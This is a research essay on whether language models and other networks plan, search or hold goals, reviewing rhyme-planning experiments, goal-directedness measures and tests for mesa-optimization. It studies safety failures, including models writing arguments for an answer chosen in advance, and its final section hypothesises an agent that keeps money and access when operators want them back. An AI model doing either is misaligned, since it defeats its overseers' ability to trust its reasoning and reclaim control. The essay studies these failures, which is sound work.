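Later studies disagree about how common planning is, partly because they use different tests. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines of couplets with one rhyme and those with the other, then added this difference at a single position. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they added the difference for "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Adding the difference at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in all the models, and they conclude that planning is universal.

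That conclusion depends on what counts as a plan. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line is much like changing the word itself, and so changes which words rhyme with it. A model that improvised could attend to that word just before choosing a rhyme, so it would also respond to the change. Changing activations at the newline is more informative, because a model that uses a rhyme stored there has begun working on the rhyme before starting the second line. Changes at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

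*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found the same difference with activation patching. They replaced the activations at one position with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. For some of the larger models, the table gives the percentage of second lines that then ended with the other poem's rhyme.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
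| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest model of every family, but only Gemma-3 27B used this information. Five attention heads carried most of it from the last word to the newline. The experiments used only five pairs of poems, but the gap between the models is far too large for the small sample to explain. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed no effect, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model stores a plan at the newline.

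Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Changing features had an effect only right before the rhyme. Replacing all the activations at the newline changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin also found that random features have their greatest effect right before the output, so the most sensitive position isn't necessarily where a model chooses the rhyme. This is less of a problem for the original result, where the sensitive position was several words before the output. Jacopin thinks the new results limit where the original finding applies but don't refute it.

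In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes that word and shapes the text leading up to it. A stored rhyme that doesn't affect the earlier text meets only the first condition. They began with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" before it can write "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an". Smaller models that failed often succeeded once the researchers strengthened their features for the planned word.

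On couplets, the Qwen-3 models planned much less. The larger ones could be pushed towards a new rhyme, but the words they wrote on the way made that rhyme no easier to reach. Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They removed the first line and the final word of the couplet, then had the model fill in that word. It chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second line alone contained some preparation for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, which could hide a weak effect because the model could still get the rhyme from it.

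Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-word training gives models little incentive to plan ahead. If a model wrongly predicts "a" in training, it still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Models trained on the path-star task also didn't need to plan, because they were given the correct earlier steps. Reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, since a model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

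The most capable model tested this way is Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. At the newline of the carrot couplet, the description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese", then pushed the activations toward the edited description. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, writing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some other lines were odd, so the edit didn't produce a complete new plan. The result extends the original finding to a stronger model, but again for a single couplet.

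### Reasoning in written steps

These experiments all examine what a model does within a forward pass, or how one pass affects the next few words. They show that a single pass can do more than look up an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before producing "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced those features with ones for California, it produced "Sacramento". But the number of layers still limits how many such steps a pass can perform in sequence.

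A model can get past that limit by writing out its reasoning. To find a factor of 391, for example, it can try 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 in turn, write down that each leaves a remainder, and then find that 17 × 23 is 391. Each pass needs to do only a small part of one division. Together the passes carry out a search, even if no single pass does, because the list of candidates, the test and the decision to continue can all be in the text.

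For this reason, a limit on single passes is weak evidence of a limit on the whole system. Maar and colleagues cite a sceptical argument that a system which takes constant time per token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. The time is constant for each token but not for a whole written answer. A model that adds two-digit numbers with an estimate and a small table can still work through a long calculation if it writes down the intermediate results.

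Current models can do far more than the single-pass experiments suggest. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts later results with a critique by Apple researchers, who reported that accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Reasoning models later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt. The much larger OpenAI Math Collection followed in October.

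These achievements don't show which algorithm runs inside each pass, or whether the written steps produce the answer. The maze models trained on shuffled traces wrote searches that didn't match the mazes they solved. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 differs slightly because the model wrote it after giving the answer. If the model had written the carry first, later passes could have used it.

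Planning within a pass can also influence the written reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote arguments for it. The models apparently chose the answer first and then wrote towards it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit". A researcher looking for search in such a model would need to examine both the text and the activations.

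## What would show that a network contains an optimizer with a goal

Even a researcher who finds search in a language model, in its text or in its activations, can't conclude that the model has a goal of its own. Discussions of mesa-optimizers often combine three claims that need separate evidence:

- Generality: the network runs an algorithm that works well beyond its training examples.
- Search: the algorithm generates options and uses an objective to choose among them.
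- Goal: the same objective governs what the network does across many different situations.

A network can learn a general algorithm that doesn't search. For example, a network that guides a mouse by filling in dead ends can solve very large mazes without comparing two routes. The Clock algorithm for modular addition is also general, and it doesn't compare alternatives either.

Search doesn't imply a goal either. Suppose another network lists four routes to the cheese, counts the steps in each and picks the shortest, but a later layer replaces this choice with "turn right" whenever the corridor is wide. The network searches, but its objective determines its behavior only in narrow corridors. Something similar happens in Leela's network, where the middle layers sometimes rank a winning move first and the last layers replace it with another move.

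The objective may also change from one use to the next. A car's navigation system searches for a route to whatever address the driver enters, so its destination on one trip isn't evidence of a lasting goal. A language model could contain a similar search routine and give it a new target for each problem. Researchers who observed the routine running would learn its target at that moment, but very little about what the model tends to bring about overall.

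A goal does not require search either. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C in any weather without generating any options. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly worried about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search provides enough structure to expect such an objective, but they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Does training favour search?

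One reason the 2019 paper gives for expecting search is that a short program for finding answers can replace a long list of answers. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a 2022 essay, argues that program length is the wrong measure because it ignores running time. Bogosort, for example, shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably among the shortest sorting programs, but sorting ten items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

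Programmers like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead has to find the best weights for a fixed amount of computation. The essay's example is a limit of 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory. Using some of that for search leaves the network less for better heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree, and even speculate that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

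The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes, where search might take no more resources than the alternatives. The evidence from small networks is mixed. A network trained on random mazes learned dead-end filling, while one trained on Sokoban learned to produce competing routes. The Sokoban network also reuses its layers and stores its results between moves, so search takes fewer resources in it than in a transformer.

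Chess is a more direct test. Hubinger and colleagues thought that, under reasonable limits on computation, an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Transformers now play at master level using a single pass per move, and researchers have found look-ahead in one of them but no tree search. This counts against the prediction, though not decisively, because researchers could have missed a search.

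A network that searches may still get most of its optimization from heuristics, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one plan in 10¹⁰⁰ is good enough. Finding one takes log₂ 10¹⁰⁰, or about 332 bits of optimization. If the network generates a million plans and picks the best, the choice supplies log₂ 10⁶, or about 20 bits. The heuristics that generate the plans have to supply the other 312 bits.

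Those 20 bits could still be useful. If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 random plans is on average 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical one. A network that can judge plans accurately therefore gains a lot from generating several. The scoring also determines which of many competent plans the network carries out, which may matter most for safety.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "search". The essay uses it only for evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. By that definition people hardly search at all, since they may consider only a few dozen possibilities. The essay contrasts this with John Wentworth, another writer on AI alignment, who uses "search" to mean general problem solving. For example, Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard way to solve simultaneous equations, computes the answer without trying any candidates. It is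 therefore not search in the essay's sense, but the essay's author thinks Wentworth's broader definition would include it.

Wentworth bases his case for learned search on general-purpose heuristics and on a search's ability to call itself to solve smaller problems. The distance estimate that A∗ uses in mazes works for any start and any goal, and lets the search use far less computation than trying every route. This is a good answer to the argument that search takes too much computation, if the network has to handle many different goals. A network that pursues only one goal can store heuristics for that goal and do without a general search procedure. The variety of goals in training therefore probably matters more than the difficulty of the task. The regression transformers are consistent with this, since they learned a general method only when training included enough different functions.

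### Direct and amortized optimization

Real networks may well contain a mixture. A chess grandmaster with one second to move has no time to calculate variations and relies on intuition. But years of calculating variations trained that intuition, and with ten more seconds the grandmaster might check a line or two.

The distinction between direct and amortized optimization describes the ends of this range. A direct optimizer takes the situation s it is facing and computes

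a = the action that maximizes U(s, a)

where U is its objective. An amortized optimizer has already done its work in training, by fitting a function f to many situations and good answers. It then simply outputs f(s). With more time, a direct optimizer gets closer to the best action for U, even if that action is unlike anything it has done before. More time doesn't help an amortized optimizer, and its behaviour in a new situation depends on how f extends the patterns in its training data.

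Most machine learning is amortized, but if the best way to predict good answers is to work them out, training may build a direct optimizer into the function f. This is what mesa-optimization means. Many systems combine amortized and direct optimization, as Leela's full engine does. People do too, acting mostly from habit in familiar situations and planning in new ones.

If networks are messy mixtures of heuristics, search should never appear suddenly during training, and the heuristics should be specific to each domain. A language model would use different circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, even though one tree search could handle both. The transformer architecture also makes this outcome more likely, because each layer has its own weights. A transformer that evaluated plans in ten layers would have to learn the evaluation ten times.

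The evidence from chess fits this view fairly well, because the look-ahead in Leela's network depends on attention heads that specialize in particular tactics. The clean algorithms for modular addition and shortest paths fit it less well, but a short formula solves each of those tasks completely, which is rarely true of real-world tasks. If the mixture view is right, "Is this network a mesa-optimizer?" usually has no yes-or-no answer. Researchers can still measure how much a network's choice depends on comparing options and identify the standard it uses to compare them.

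### Search and control

Abram Demski, who writes on AI alignment, thinks the focus on search leaves out too much. *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection, which examines options and picks one, from control, which steers events as they happen, as a thermostat does. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* applies this distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search for ways to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is any network that effectively steers towards an objective, whether or not it uses search.

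Demski lists methods that get gradually less like search:

- brute-force search through a large set of strategies
- search guided by heuristics
- efficient iterative methods, such as Newton's method
- direct calculation of the answer, as in calculus
- decision trees
- look-up tables

Demski sees no need to draw a line anywhere on this list, because a searcher and a controller that are equally effective are equally concerning. This is hard to dispute as an argument about consequences, but it makes the category very broad. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that it covers any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding totally myopic networks, such as one that answers each question well but doesn't steer anything beyond that question. The revised category is still vague, because Demski did not settle on a definition of "myopic".

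The same essay raises a narrower question that is more useful for research, which is whether a network represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two to act. If many of a network's behaviours draw on one stored objective, an error in that objective will skew them all in the same direction, whereas there is little reason for a set of learned bad habits to do so. By this argument, a stored objective is a better warning sign than search. It may also be easier to find, as with the channels that track the cheese in the mouse's network. But a controller needn't represent its objective anywhere, in which case observers can only infer it from behaviour.

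### Measuring goals from behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the objective its behaviour appears to optimize. By itself, this definition rules out almost nothing, because even a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A useful measure has to test a particular goal against the system's behaviour and allow for agents that pursue that goal badly.

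MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose such a measure. For a given goal, they consider every average level of success that an agent could reach. At each level, they take the policy that reaches it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. They then find the policy q in this set that best predicts what the system actually does. With n actions available at each decision, the score is

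max over q of E[Σ (log₂ q(a | s) − log₂ (1/n))]

where a is the action the system takes in situation s, and the sum runs over its decisions. The score is the number of bits by which the goal improves on random guessing.

Suppose a mouse comes to a fork where the cheese is equally often on the left and the right. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the goal "reach the cheese" scores 1 bit per fork. If it finds the cheese 90% of the time on either side, the goal scores 0.53 bits. If it always turns left, "reach the cheese" scores 0 and "go left" scores 1. But if the cheese is always on the left, both goals score 1 bit for a mouse that always turns left. The measure can distinguish two goals only if they lead to different behavior in some of the test mazes, so some mazes need to have the cheese on the right.

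A high score is evidence for the goal claim in the situations tested, but it doesn't show whether the network searches. A look-up table that contains the right turn for every maze would get the highest score. So would a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because the set of policies includes those that succeed less often than chance. The result also depends on which goals the researcher thinks to test.

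Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind is objective. They object, among other things, that such measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. In a maze with no cheese, the measure gives 0 to both a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering at random. They say this shows only that the measure can't tell the two apart. They mention a partial remedy from Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what an agent can do and then how fully it uses those abilities for a task.

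Another objection is that a goal can be described in more or less detail. A mouse in a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Its behaviour in one maze fits many such descriptions, so limited evidence can't establish a single correct one. For safety, however, researchers mostly need to distinguish goals that would lead to different actions in situations they care about, and they can build tests for that.

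The measure is harder to apply when agents interact. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on what it expects from the first. A mouse that turns away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. AI agents increasingly work with people and other agents, so this limits the measure where it would be most useful.

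Rajcic and Søgaard also criticize attempts to find goals inside networks. Different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the network. A mouse that represents only "something yellow" is still looking for cheese if cheese is the only yellow thing around. To test whether goals can be detected inside networks, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

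The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. It shows that those weights have no common code that the probes could read, but a particular network could still have an identifiable objective. Researchers who study the Sokoban network edit that network's own channels and watch what changes, rather than applying a universal goal detector. The two tasks were also ordinary classification problems, so calling them goals is a stretch. The argument about yellow things is stronger, because no examination of the network alone can establish what its representations will pick out in a new environment.

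### Explanations that fit an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found small regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many regions that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports the same kind of false positive in neural networks. It runs BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the activations correlate with whether the review is positive, and a simple probe predicts this better than chance.

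Chance alone can produce many such results. A researcher who checks 200 neurons at the usual 5% threshold should expect about ten apparent matches even if none is real. Standard statistical corrections solve this problem, but they don't rule out real effects that have nothing to do with training. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a probe can often recover information that the network never learned to use. According to the paper, methods that extract features, find circuits or match networks to algorithms have all produced plausible explanations of random networks.

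The paper regards a different problem as more basic, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. It describes an explanation e by its average error over a set of questions about the network:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. The evidence identifies an explanation only if no rival has an equally low error. For example, "the network fills in dead ends" and "the network compares all routes" both predict the same output for every maze without loops. Testing more loop-free mazes therefore can't distinguish them, but testing a few mazes with loops might.

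Experiments that change a network's activations distinguish between explanations better than observation does, but they can also fail to do so, as the coset interventions on group operations showed. The paper attributes much of this to backup mechanisms, any of which can produce the behaviour alone.

The simplest safeguard is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. With 20 random copies, the probability that the trained network gives the strongest result by chance is 1/21, just under 5%. The paper calls this a low bar and suggests further comparisons, such as networks with only one block randomized or networks from partway through training. For claims about search, a better comparison would be a trained network that plays fairly well without planning. In Sokoban, for instance, future box movements are almost as easy to read from a network with no memory between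 moves, so being able to read them isn't specific evidence of planning.

Researchers also need a network that they know contains an objective, so that they can test their methods on it. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk on work in progress at FAR AI, Garriga-Alonso describes building toy models that contain rewards and checking whether interpretability methods can find the rewards. They were very easy to find in the first toy models, but Garriga-Alonso considered those models unrealistic. The idea is still sound, because if a method can't find an objective that someone deliberately put into a network, its failure to find one elsewhere is no evidence that none is there.

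### Search that researchers could miss

A negative result often comes from testing something much narrower than the original question. Garriga-Alonso hypothesized that networks store candidate plans along with evaluations of them, and that probes could read both. A network might instead search over parts of plans or over constraints. Someone planning a long trip usually chooses a flight first, because almost any plan will need one, rather than comparing complete itineraries. A chess player may look for the threat that every good move has to answer. A probe for complete plans would find nothing in a network that worked like this.

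The Sokoban network is a real example. In 2024, its researchers missed the competing routes it contained, which were spread in pieces over many squares.

Researchers can also miss planning by testing the wrong inputs. If a network plans only when its simpler heuristics fail, familiar problems won't trigger the planning. For example, if researchers had tested the transformer that finds paths in trees only on short paths, they would have concluded that its stored partial paths were irrelevant.

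A search may also extend over many forward passes, as when a language model tries out factors in writing. An agent with a notepad or access to other programs can continue such a search for hours, but each pass examined separately might reveal only heuristics for choosing the next word. Reading the text isn't always enough either, as the maze models trained on shuffled traces showed.

### Five tests

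No single experiment can establish all three claims. The following tests build on one another, and a maze network serves as the example throughout.

1. Break the shortcut. The experimenter lists rules that would explain the network's success and builds mazes in which each rule gives a wrong answer, for instance by adding loops or several exits from the start. Success supports generality, but only against the rules on the list.

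2. Vary the computing steps. A recurrent network can run for longer before it moves, and a language model can write more or less before it answers. If the network searches, extra steps should help most on problems with long or deceptive solutions. A language model also needs a control with meaningless filler text, which may help too. Improvement isn't specific to search, since dead-end filling also benefits from extra steps.

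3. Change the represented goal. The experimenter edits the activations that mark the cheese so that they mark a different cell, which the mouse can reach only by first moving away from it. A rule such as "take the passage that points towards the mark" will fail here. A planner should form a complete new route, which probes can look for before the mouse moves. Failure is harder to interpret, because a real planner may have heuristics tuned to the old goal. An A∗ search with a new goal but an estimate of the distance to the old one will waste time in the wrong part of the maze.

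4. Find the scoring step. There should be at least two candidate routes inside the network and some quantity that measures how good each one is. If one route scores 0.7 and the other 0.6, lowering the first score to 0.65 should leave the choice unchanged, while lowering it to 0.55 should reverse it. The score also has to depend on where a route leads. Almost every network that picks from a list gives each option a number, so a number alone isn't enough.

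5. Check that the result decides the output. The experimenter reverses the outcome of the comparison, leaves everything else alone and records how often the mouse takes the other route. This has to work in unfamiliar mazes too, and in mazes where the suspected objective conflicts with the one that training rewarded. If the mouse follows the comparison in 95% of training mazes but only 30% of new ones, the network has a search procedure whose objective doesn't govern its behaviour in general.

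The third test addresses the concern about mesa-optimizers most directly, because it shows whether the network can apply its skills to a target that training never rewarded. The scoring test is the hardest to carry out, and researchers haven't yet found a network that passes it cleanly. Even the Sokoban network has no single score for a complete plan. All five tests need the comparisons described above with random networks, trained networks that rely on heuristics, and networks that contain a known planner.

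### Why the absence of search is weak reassurance

A network could fail every test for search and still do serious harm, because a learned habit can produce the same action as a long calculation. The mouse that runs to the empty corner, for example, navigates competently to the wrong target, though nobody has found a search inside it.

Demski considers the objection that a network would have no reason to memorize effective strategies for an objective it was never trained on. One answer is that the wrong objective can earn full reward in training, as "go to the end of the level" did in CoinRun, so the network practises strategies for the wrong objective as well as the intended one. Demski also argues that some harmful strategies are useful for almost any goal, so a network could learn them without planning. For example, an agent trained on many business tasks might learn to keep money and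 access because both usually help, and still keep them when its operators want them back.

A direct optimizer can find a harmful plan that nobody has tried, while an amortized one mostly recombines what worked in training. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* tentatively suggests that, at the same level of ability, a network that searches is more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations. If so, good evidence that a network doesn't search would lower the estimated risk of such failures. But that evidence would have to cover everything the system does over many forward passes, because a series of habitual steps, each sensible given the last, can add up to a search.

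A simple algorithm isn't necessarily predictable either. The same essay mentions the 3n + 1 rule, which halves even numbers and triples odd ones and adds one. Starting from 27, the sequence climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1, which would be hard to guess from the rule. A researcher could understand a network's algorithm completely and still have to run it to find out what it does.

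Rajcic and Søgaard therefore recommend observing how AI systems behave in realistic simulations under different conditions, without first deciding whether they have goals. This avoids many of the problems of definition, and it would detect harmful behavior equally well whether it came from habit or planning. But a simulation is informative only if it resembles the situations the system will face, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these keep changing as people find new uses for AI agents.
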